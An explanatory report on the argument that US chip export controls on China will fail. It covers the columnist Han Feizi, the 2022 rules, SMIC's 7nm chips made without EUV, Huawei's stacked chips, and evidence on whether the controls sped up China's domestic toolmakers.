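# Han Feizi's argument that US chip export controls on China will fail

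## Who Han Feizi is, what the US controls do, and why he expects them to fail

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and the American engineers who know how to run those machines. Under these export controls, a company needs a government licence to send a listed product to China, and the government often refuses one. American officials defend the controls on grounds of national security. Critics expect them to fail, because Chinese firms will find ways around them or because the pressure will strengthen the industry that the US government wants to hold back.

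Han Feizi is the pen name of a columnist at Asia Times, an English-language news site, who writes about China's economy and society. His early columns cover social trust, industrial policy, growth and solar power. None is identifiably about chips, so it is unclear whether he expects the controls to fail, or why. The documented versions of the argument are by other people, several of them at Asia Times, and cannot be treated as evidence of his views.

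### The columnist

Most public information about Han Feizi comes from a 4 January 2024 article by Bradley K. Martin, an associate editor of Asia Times. Martin was answering readers on Reddit, one of whom had claimed that Han Feizi did not exist. He had never spoken to the columnist and did not know his real name, but a couple of senior editors did, and they told him that the columnist is ethnic Chinese. The byline describes a Beijing-based veteran of the financial industry. The pen name means "Master Han Fei" and is the title of a book that supposedly contains the writings of Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher executed in 233 BCE (Goldin 2013, *Dao Companion to the Philosophy of Han Fei*).

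Asia Times began in 1995 as a printed newspaper in Bangkok, under a Thai media owner, and later went online only. Martin also disclosed that its largest shareholder is now Chinese, in reply to a reader who suspected Western business interests behind the site. He did not name the shareholder or give the size of the stake, and the disclosure is not evidence that anyone directs what the columnist writes. The columnist's pseudonym probably matters more, because readers cannot check whether he, as a finance professional, has a stake in the companies or markets he discusses. His claims therefore have to rest on evidence that other people can look up.

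He does describe his life in his columns, in the third person. In "From low trust to high in China", which Asia Times published before Martin's article, he recalls living in Beijing more than twenty years ago and leaving with a bad impression. He later worked in Hong Kong, decided to leave after the 2019 protests, and moved back after Covid delayed him for two years. The column disputes the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's view that social trust grows out of liberal institutions and that governments cannot create it. Han Feizi's counterexample is Beijing, where he says students leave laptops unguarded in the library and bank clerks have become helpful. He credits surveillance cameras, an anti-corruption campaign and a public complaints hotline, among other things. He concedes that Beijing may not represent China and that surface politeness may hide deeper trouble.

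Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, appears once in that column, in a list of large private companies that Fukuyama's theory had supposedly ruled out. The column's argument resembles the case against chip controls, since in both China does something that a Western theory rules out. But he does not apply this argument to semiconductors there, so the resemblance is a poor basis for crediting him with a forecast.

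Han Feizi very likely began writing for Asia Times after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. The phone's processor was made in China by a method that many observers had thought the controls would put out of reach. His earliest dated column in Asia Times' listings is "Time once again to make superhero of China economy", from 27 December 2023. "To grow or to recut China's pie, that is the question" followed on 9 January 2024, and a column on China's solar industry on 5 February. His column on trust is undated, but Martin was still calling him the site's newest contributor in January 2024. If he has cited the phone, he was citing evidence already in the news and deserves no credit for predicting it.

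Asia Times' index of chip articles from December 2022 to November 2023 lists nothing under Han Feizi's name, and neither does its continuation to July 2024. But he could easily have written a chip column that isn't listed. The index omits, for example, a piece of 4 January 2024 on chipmaking machines by Jeff Pao, who wrote much of the site's chip coverage. It also stops well before January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, drew worldwide attention and revived the debate.

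### How the industry makes an advanced chip

A chip is a piece of silicon with a very large number of tiny switches called transistors. Smaller transistors fit more densely, and denser chips generally do more work for the same electricity. The industry groups its manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, labelled in nanometres, such as 14nm, 7nm and 5nm. A human hair is 100,000nm wide, according to TRT World's *Why China’s big chip breakthrough has rattled the US*. The labels once corresponded to a physical dimension but no longer do, so "7nm" is best read as the name of a generation. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told TRT World that 7nm is only one generation behind 5nm, and that many mid-range phones used 7nm chips or older ones.

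Many companies design chips but don't own a factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry in the world, and SMIC is the largest in China.

The most important step for the controls is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the silicon. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm light, and the shorter wavelength lets them print finer lines in a single pass. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and under American pressure it has not supplied them to China. A foundry with only DUV machines can still reach finer nodes by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

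### The October 2022 rules

The US government was already restricting Chinese technology companies before 2022. The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the list as one of foreign companies and other bodies barred from procuring designated technologies. By late September 2022, Rakesh Kumar wrote in Fortune, the government had also reportedly stopped Nvidia and others from shipping certain AI chips to China, and had barred recipients of its new chip subsidies from expanding advanced production there for at least ten years.

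The rules of 7 October 2022 went further because they applied to a country and a level of technology, regardless of the customer. Under their test for AI chips, a chip needed a licence if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, and its connections also met the second limit. A manufacturer could make a legal version by slowing the connections without changing the processor.

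A second group of provisions covered factories. Suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to any plant in China making logic chips, which process data, at the 16/14nm node or finer. (TSMC calls this generation 16nm and most of its rivals call it 14nm.) The same applied to plants making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18nm or finer, or NAND, the storage in phones and drives, with 128 or more stacked layers. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to help such a plant develop or produce chips. This mattered because the machines need constant servicing and adjustment by specialists. The rules also covered parts and technology for supercomputers.

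The US controls covered more than American exports. A chip made in Taiwan could fall under them if its production depended on American software or tools, as almost all advanced production does. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls* overstated their effect when it judged that the coverage of third countries and American engineers made it virtually impossible to transfer advanced chip technology to China. In January 2024 Asia Times ran a report by Pao headed "China gets banned Nvidia AI chips via gray markets".

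The controls were also weak because they depended on allies. CSIS notes that Dutch controls covered only a small number of products, although the most critical equipment comes from the Netherlands, and that Japan required licenses for 23 types of technology without naming China as a country of concern. South Korean companies with memory plants in China obtained exemptions within days of the announcement.

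The legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that officials meant the rules to cut off the chips that support China's military modernisation, intelligence surveillance and broader economy. The official justification reproduced in SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* is narrower, citing China's work on exascale supercomputers (machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second), its ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the military's use of such systems. Jake Sullivan, then the president's national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech three weeks before the rules. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

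These aims require different evidence. Outsiders can hardly observe whether China's weapons laboratories are being denied chips, but they can at least estimate how far US capability is ahead of China's.

### The case that the controls will fail

The argument that US chip controls will fail predates the October 2022 rules. On 3 October, four days before the rules appeared, Asia Times published an article by Scott Foster, an analyst at Lightstream Research in Tokyo, under a headline describing China as "on course to elude" American bans on chipmaking equipment. Within ten days of the announcement, the site had also run one article by David P. Goldman, with a headline calling the chip ban "extreme self-harm", and another by Foster, with a headline about the policy hurting American firms more than Chinese ones. Editors often write headlines, so these are weak evidence of the writers' reasoning,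 but they do show that Foster and Goldman were making the case at Asia Times more than a year before the earliest dated Han Feizi column.

Across these writers and later ones, the case has three premises:

- **Chinese firms can work around the limits.** They can make a restricted chip with older machines or buy it through intermediaries. They can also get more out of the computing power they already have, which is the route that Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) emphasises.
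- **Pressure speeds up self-sufficiency.** Brookings says that the controls may be accelerating the progress in AI that they are designed to impede. In October 2023 Asia Times ran an article by Foster whose title made the same claim about China's supply of its own chips.
- **American firms lose their market.** Every sale that a licence officer refuses is revenue that an American company does not earn, and a Chinese competitor may earn it instead.

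The second premise depends on a change in what Chinese buyers want. A Chinese foundry that is free to buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its production on an unproven domestic one. Once the foreign machine is unavailable, or might become so next year, the domestic supplier gains a paying customer and a factory where it can find its machine's faults. The third premise supports the second, because the revenue American suppliers lose can pay for Chinese research.

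The first premise is in some tension with the other two. If smuggling and stockpiling gave Chinese firms all the foreign chips they wanted, the firms would feel little pressure to replace those chips, and American suppliers would lose fewer sales. The argument works best as a sequence: workarounds keep Chinese companies going, at some cost, until domestic suppliers are good enough to take over. It then depends heavily on how long that takes. A defender of the controls can accept the whole sequence and reply that the controls were meant to cause several years of delay while AI was advancing fastest.

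Not everyone who says the controls are failing wants them removed. In September 2023, almost a year after the rules, SemiAnalysis wrote that it was "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing, but it also called them "lackluster", a complaint that they were too weak. Someone who holds that view expects better-drafted controls to work. Foster and Goldman, by contrast, thought the policy itself was doing the damage, so tighter rules would presumably do more. Restrictions on China also benefit some American firms while hurting others, which complicates the third premise. SemiAnalysis estimated that Apple gained some 35 to 45 million iPhone sales as a direct result of the earlier action against Huawei.

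### Three meanings of "fail"

Some people say the controls have failed because they have not frozen Chinese chipmaking. Foster used this standard when he told The Washington Times (2023) that Huawei's new phone "completely shatters the announced intent" of the sanctions, which he took to be keeping China from going below 14nm. This standard is the easiest to apply, since a single working chip settles the question, but it is harsh because it treats a small, expensive output the same as a large, cheap one. SMIC had also passed 14nm before the October 2022 rules existed. Asia Times carried Foster's article on SMIC's 7nm process on 25 July 2022, more than two months earlier, after the research firm TechInsights had found the process in a chip for mining bitcoin. The rules therefore could not stop SMIC from getting below 14nm, but they could still limit how many such chips it made and how much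 further it advanced.

A different claim is that the controls have not preserved an American lead, which was Sullivan's aim. China can improve every year and still fall further behind if the US improves faster. In the same interview, Foster said that China still could not make the most advanced chips, as small as 2nm, partly because its firms could not obtain EUV machines. SemiAnalysis thought that the phone's processor would have been near the front of the field in 2021, which put it roughly two years behind. The phone was a clear failure for Washington on the first meaning, but on the second that depends on whether the gap would have been smaller without the controls. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) makes a related point about AI, that export controls can succeed as controls and still miss their strategic goal.

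The last meaning is that the controls backfire, harming the United States more than they help it. This claim is the hardest of the three to test. It requires estimating how many sales American firms lost and how much stronger Chinese suppliers became, both compared with a world without the controls. It also requires putting a value on whatever delay the controls imposed on China's armed forces and AI developers, which has no market price. Two people could agree that the controls slowed China considerably and reduced American sales, yet disagree about whether the delay was worth the lost sales.

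The US government has itself found at least once that its controls fell short. According to the think tank CSIS, the Commerce Department concluded in May 2020 that putting Huawei on the Entity List had an effect but did not achieve its goals. The department responded by requiring foreign foundries that used American tools to get a licence to make Huawei's chips.

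## Whether SMIC's 7nm chips show that the controls were circumvented

The usual evidence that the controls failed is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, although none of the Han Feizi columns described above relies on it. Huawei launched the phone on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. Her department runs the export controls, and Chinese state media emphasized the timing, with one editorial declaring that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". Within days TechInsights had taken the phone apart and found that SMIC had made its processor, the Huawei-designed Kirin 9000S, on N+2, the second version of SMIC's 7nm process.

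The earlier controls seriously damaged Huawei's phone business for about three years before SMIC could supply a replacement chip. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. In early 2023, after the 2020 rules had cut it off from TSMC, it hoped to sell 30 million. It raised that target to about 40 million with the new chip, and analysts close to its suppliers spoke of 60 million for 2024, a quarter of the 2019 total.

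### How SMIC reached 7nm without EUV

The best DUV machines can print lines about 38nm wide, according to the political economist Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*. With gaps of the same width, the pattern repeats every 76nm or so, a distance that engineers call the pitch. Advanced chips need some pitches of 40nm or less. Multi-patterning closes the difference, and its most common form works like this:

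1. The machine prints a row of temporary ridges, for example at a pitch of 80nm.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin film.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, so that film remains only on the two sides of each ridge.
4. It removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, and the pitch is 40nm.
5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

A factory can also treat the walls as new ridges and repeat the process, which divides the original pitch by four. SMIC appears to do this on N+3, the successor to N+2. In a teardown for SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred that SMIC prints at a 128nm pitch and ends with silicon fins, the upright part of each transistor, 32nm apart.

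The result is a set of unbroken parallel lines, which the factory must then cut into pieces with further exposures. Each exposure must line up with the pattern already on the wafer to within a few nanometres. Every added exposure, coating and etch is another chance for dust or misalignment to ruin a chip. If each of thirty extra steps left 99% of the chips intact, only 74% would survive all thirty. The added steps also take machine time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged AI processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar nodes, though packaging accounts for some of that.

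SMIC was repeating a known method in 2023. CSIS points out that TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips without EUV by 2018. The phone mainly surprised people who had assumed that blocking EUV machines would block 7nm.

### What a poor yield costs

A foundry pays for the whole wafer whether or not the chips on it work, so

cost per good chip = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield).

Doubling the yield halves the processing cost of each good chip. If a wafer costs $9,000 to process (an invented figure) and holds 450 phone processors of about 140 square millimetres, roughly the size of a recent Kirin, a 40% yield gives 180 good chips at $50 each, and an 80% yield gives 360 at $25 each.

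Multi-patterning also raises the wafer cost. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated that making a 5nm chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the total cost, so the whole process would cost about 20% more by their estimate. In the example, that raises the cost of a chip from $25 to $30 at an 80% yield. If the extra steps also reduced the yield to 60%, the chip would cost $40, with the lower yield adding $10 and the extra processing $5.

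SMIC's actual yields are uncertain. In 2023 some commentators put N+2's yield at 10%. Patel and colleagues called that nonsense and reported about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly double TSMC's rate on comparable processes, though they admitted this was hearsay. The newer estimates are mostly for AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports a 20% yield on the chips made for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* gives a forecast of 30% for Huawei's AI chips at the end of 2025, but the source is a snippet of a bank's report posted on social media.

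These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−area × defect density). With 0.14 defects per square centimetre, a 140 square millimetre phone chip yields 82% and a 600 square millimetre AI chip 43%. A 20% yield on the larger chip implies about 0.27 defects per square centimetre, at which the phone chip would still yield 69%. It would cost $29 in the example, compared with $24 at the 2023 defect rate. The exact numbers are unreliable, because the model leaves out chips that work but run too slowly or too hot, and the 600 square millimetres is an assumption. Still, a low yield on AI chips doesn't show that Huawei's phone chips are a subsidised stunt.

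### Which controls SMIC got past

SMIC was selling 7nm chips before the October 2022 rules, possibly as early as July 2021, and according to CSIS it had been working on N+2 since early 2020. The Kirin 9000S is therefore mostly a test of the older rules, especially the terms on which the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020.

Those terms were weak because officials had to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below, and very little equipment is used only for that. CSIS heard from industry sources that a factory moving between 14nm and 10nm can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its machines. Tools that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia often needed no licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. The listing definitely blocked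 almost nothing except EUV equipment, and American firms aren't the main suppliers of that. SMIC could buy the tools for a 7nm line legally, so at this stage it was working within the rules.

The episode also reflects poorly on the October 2022 rules, which were supposed to push China's best factories back to older nodes. They seem to have worked for a while against YMTC, a memory maker that dropped a planned 232-layer chip, but SMIC moved forward.

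Fuller blames the licensing. A source close to American toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was approving equipment widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. He also says that SMIC evaded the controls. It ordered machines for its older factories that only its advanced Shanghai plant could plausibly use, and outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts. His account of the licensing rests on one anonymous interview, and CSIS's sources said that officials had refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants since August 2021. Both accounts could be right if the approved equipment went somewhere other than those plants.

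The lithography rule contained a plain mistake. It covered DUV machines able to print features of 45nm or smaller, and it calculated that size by multiplying the wavelength of the light by a factor for tolerable blur, then dividing by a number describing the lens. The rule set the blur factor at 0.35. For the best DUV machines, which use 193nm light and have a lens value of 1.35, the formula gives 50nm. They therefore fell outside the rule, although in practice they print at 38nm.

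Governments then tried to close the gap with a different measure, how accurately a machine lines up one layer with another. The Dutch rules of June 2023 required a licence for machines accurate to 1.5nm or better. This left out ASML's 1980Di, from the family of machines that TSMC had used for 7nm production. In October 2023 the United States extended the limit to 2.4nm, which covered the 1980Di, and claimed authority over lithography machines with any American content. But the Dutch rules took effect only in 2024, and Chinese firms had bought heavily in the third quarter of 2023. Patel and colleagues had heard by then that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced DUV machines and had many more on order.

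SMIC still depended heavily on foreign equipment when the phone came out. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm factory needs. Industry officials also thought Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. SMIC had escaped a particular set of rules using mostly American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

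### Could tighter rules have worked?

Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president who pioneered the type of DUV lithography that SMIC uses, told Bloomberg News in October 2023 that the United States could not completely prevent China from improving its chips. He said SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with machines it already had. Patel and colleagues agreed about 5nm but wrote that the United States and its allies "could stop the Chinese semiconductor industry in its tracks" by restricting DUV machines, the servicing of machines already in China, and supplies such as the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography.

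The disagreement is about what happens to a machine after delivery. Lin's position is strongest if SMIC's engineers can keep their existing tools running and improve with practice. CSIS gives this some support, having judged that SMIC lacked operating experience more than equipment in 2021. Fuller and SemiAnalysis's argument depends on the tools declining without foreign parts and expertise, and there is some evidence for that too. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* reported that equipment problems had lowered the company's yields and disrupted production. American toolmakers are not allowed to service their advanced machines in China, so SMIC's own engineers do some of the maintenance without the formal qualifications.

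Both sides had made forecasts by the end of 2023. Fuller expected strict licensing and wear on unserviced machines to eventually push SMIC back from 7nm to 14nm. SMIC has advanced since then, but he also considered a middle scenario in which some licences continued and 7nm production survived or even grew. Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, made on a process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, if the restrictions stayed as they were. The restrictions tightened a month later. SMIC's next process arrived on time but fell short of that density.

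### The Kirin 9030

SMIC's N+3 process appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called it a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology and found it significantly less dense than 5nm from TSMC or Samsung. The later SemiAnalysis teardown measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that does use EUV, has 107.7 million.

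Matching N6 without EUV is impressive engineering. One set of wires on the chip is more closely spaced than the equivalent wires in Intel's newest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner warn that this comparison is cherry-picked because the rest of the process is well behind Intel's. The chip also performs much worse than its density suggests. Apple's 2020 M1 is 57% faster per core on integer arithmetic at similar power. Apple's current low-power core outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Both Huawei's core designs and the manufacturing contribute to this gap.

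Overall, Ahmad and Wagner rate the Kirin 9030 Pro as similar to three-year-old Android flagships. In 2023, SemiAnalysis rated the Kirin 9000S as comparable to Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old. These are loose comparisons by the same firm, but they suggest that Huawei's phone chips improved considerably while still falling further behind. This is evidence against the claim that the controls stopped China and fits fairly well with the claim that they preserved a lead, though it doesn't settle how much of the lead is due to the controls.

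SMIC can probably advance its process at least one more step. Ahmad and Wagner outline a possible N+4 process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5nm process. They expect this step to be harder than the previous one because more layers would need quadruple patterning.

Estimates of volume differ widely. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called that estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000. Poor maintenance could keep output below capacity, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. SMIC is also no longer the only Chinese company making 7nm chips. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says the Hua Hong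 group expects to process several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing the technology to Hua Hong on the government's instructions. Controls aimed at SMIC alone will therefore matter less.

### LogicFolding

Huawei has responded to the limits of DUV by stacking circuits vertically. In May 2026 it announced a design approach that includes LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two dies (pieces of silicon) and bonds the dies face to face. This shortens the distance signals have to travel, which saves time and power. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which Huawei unveiled on 1 October 2026.

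Teardowns followed within days. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes one by the video channel Geekerwan. It found a computing die made on N+3 above a second die made on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. The lower die holds cache (fast memory close to the processor) and the input and output circuits. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, and Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. Bùi gives Huawei more credit, reporting that each major block spans both dies, with its cache directly below the circuits that use it, and that the connections are much denser than AMD's. But Huawei's plans for the next five years depend on splitting the logic itself between dies,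 which is harder.

凤凰网's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner had already objected that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but only one layer's area. Counting the area of both dies reduces the new figure to 119 million, about a quarter less than the 155 million Huawei gives for the previous chip. They calculate that, by Huawei's method, a stacked AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million, well above Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million.

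The gains in speed and power are more plausible than the density figure. Huawei says that, for the same performance, the main processor cores use 41% less power and the graphics processor 58% less. The research firm Bernstein thinks the chip has cut Huawei's gap with Apple to about three years, from about four with the previous generation. If that is right, Huawei has partly caught up without better lithography.

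Huawei's new chip needs two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, where the Kirin 9030 needed one of about 140, and a fault in bonding them can waste both. Only the Pro Max and the versions above it have the new chip. A social media user cited by 凤凰网 thinks the yield of finished packages may still be somewhat low. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told reporters just before the launch that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Huawei also says the chip has no American-made components, according to Amir's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't establish whose machines made the components.

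SMIC still has no EUV machine. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, lists lithography first among the gaps that still hold China back. China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

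## Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is part of a larger effort to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. Critics of the US controls, such as Foster, argue that the controls sped this effort up, and they are probably right. Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since 2022, and there is some evidence from an earlier US rule that a ban helps the Chinese firms that make substitutes. But it is much less clear how much of the growth would have happened without the controls, and Chinese chipmakers still spend most of their equipment budgets on foreign machines.

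### How a ban creates a captive market

The argument is that when a ban cuts off better foreign machines, Chinese factories turn to domestic suppliers. Those suppliers then use the new revenue and practice, along with state money, to build better machines. Some customers might eventually choose those machines even without the ban.

The first step, American suppliers losing Chinese business, has only partly happened. *Securing Technological Leadership*, by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that American suppliers affected by controls on selected Chinese firms stopped selling to Chinese customers. Toolmakers kept more of their business. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that many American toolmakers said in 2025 that their sales to China were still rising, though significantly less than if Chinese chipmakers were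 not designing their factories to do without American machines.

Buyers who lose an American supplier don't always choose a Chinese one. Huawei replaced chip-testing machines from Teradyne, an American company, with machines from Advantest, a Japanese company that the controls did not bind. *Backfire*, an October 2025 study by ITIF, a US think tank that wants few chip controls, reports that Advantest's share of the world market for testers rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024, mostly by taking share from Teradyne. That shift hurts the United States but does little for Chinese self-sufficiency.

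Hwatsing, which makes machines that polish wafers flat, is the clearest case of a Chinese supplier gaining sales and practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's share of the world market for these machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it Hwatsing's. SMIC and China's main memory makers use the machines, and CSET says this is helping Hwatsing's research.

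The last step in the argument, that more revenue leads to better machines, is mostly inference. CSET expects Chinese toolmakers to reinvest some of their new revenue in research, but it warns that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor guide to what a company's machines can do.

### What Chinese toolmakers have gained

Published figures for the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment differ a lot. China's semiconductor industry association puts it at 35% in 2025, up ten percentage points in a year, according to van Gerven (2026) in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2%. Both can be right. 이 (2026) explains in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* that domestic tools account for about 23% of the money Chinese firms spend on new equipment but 35%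 of the tools installed. If both figures describe the same year's purchases, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

Yole's series is more useful for judging growth because it starts before the October 2022 rules. It rises from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and Yole projects 39% by 2030.

The growth is very uneven across types of tool. The table shows Chinese companies' share of the world market, combining CSET's figures with an update by Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*.

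| Tool type | What it does | Change, 2019–2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between steps | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | Cuts the pattern into the wafer and removes residue | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Adds thin layers of material | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern | About 0 | 0.2% |

Within these categories, Chinese companies have gained mainly in machines that are easier to make. They held less than 1% of the 2024 market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build films one layer of atoms at a time and are needed for the most advanced chips. In 2025, Chinese companies also lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment. These figures may understate what China can make, because they rely on revenue that companies report themselves and leave out tools that a conglomerate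 builds only for its own use.

The same companies do much better at home. Van Gerven reports that domestic firms now supply more than 40% of China's etching and thin-film deposition equipment. CSIS thinks the recent gains probably reflect sales to factories that make older types of chips. Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for two heating steps on SMIC's 28nm lines.

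### How much would have happened anyway

China was trying to build this industry long before the controls. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and in 2015 launched Made in China 2025, a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding so far, nearly three times the $52.7 billion in the main American chip subsidy law. The fund's second phase, begun in 2019, put much of its money into toolmakers, and its third phase is expected to invest over $47 billion more. Hwatsing grew out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000.

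ITIF says Huawei also began reducing its reliance on American technology in 2012, after a critical report from a US congressional committee, and had received $75 billion in state support by 2019. Some of what Huawei achieved after 2019 therefore came from work it had already done, although that work was partly preparation for US restrictions it expected.

Demand has also been unusually strong. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes the toolmakers' growth to AI investment, new memory factories and import substitution. The Korean report by 이 also cites a worldwide shortage of equipment, which would push Chinese buyers towards local machines regardless of US policy.

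CSIS makes the best case that the controls mattered. The state had supported toolmakers since 2014, but domestic machines still had only 10 to 15% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened, because customers did not want them. Their share then rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the controls made customers more willing to buy domestic machines. But subsidies for complicated machinery can take a decade to show results, so some acceleration in the early 2020s was likely even without the controls.

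Some state policy is also a response to the controls. Beijing reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, and TrendForce reports a target of 70% for older processes by 2027. Beijing might eventually have imposed such a rule even if foreign machines had remained freely available, but it would have had much less reason to ask its chipmakers to accept worse machines.

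When an interviewer asked in 2026 how Huawei had come up with LogicFolding, its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, replied that the company would not have done it without American pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* quotes him thanking the US for enabling China's chip industry "to truly grow". He also acknowledged that Huawei's chip production is some years behind, according to TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*. Xu's account is good evidence of why Huawei changed its plans but weaker evidence about the whole industry, and he has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that the controls are futile.

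### Studies that attempt a comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese toolmakers would have done with the same subsidies and demand but no controls. According to Yole's figures, the domestic share rose by about 15 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. The controls account for about 11 of those points if the share would have risen by one point a year anyway, but only about three if it would have risen by three points a year.

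*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an older US rule that provides a real comparison group. In 2006 the US government proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. After a review it dropped 18 of them, and the rule took effect in 2007 for the other 59. The paper compares Chinese companies that had been importing the restricted goods with those that had been importing only the dropped goods.

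The restricted group's purchases of the controlled goods from the US fell by 89.5% of their earlier average, and its purchases from all countries by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US imports. At the same time, the group's research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Among Chinese companies that already supplied the restricted group with the controlled goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

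This is the strongest evidence that a ban can stimulate Chinese innovation, but it is a limited guide to chipmaking tools. Officials dropped the 18 categories partly because they had less military value and were available elsewhere, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Patents also measure effort better than results, since a company can file many patents on a machine that is still worse than the one it used to import.

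Studies of the Entity List give less encouraging results for the companies on it:

- Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones. Patent applications fell by 9.9%, or 14.0% after an adjustment for quality, and the whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listing did not increase research spending.
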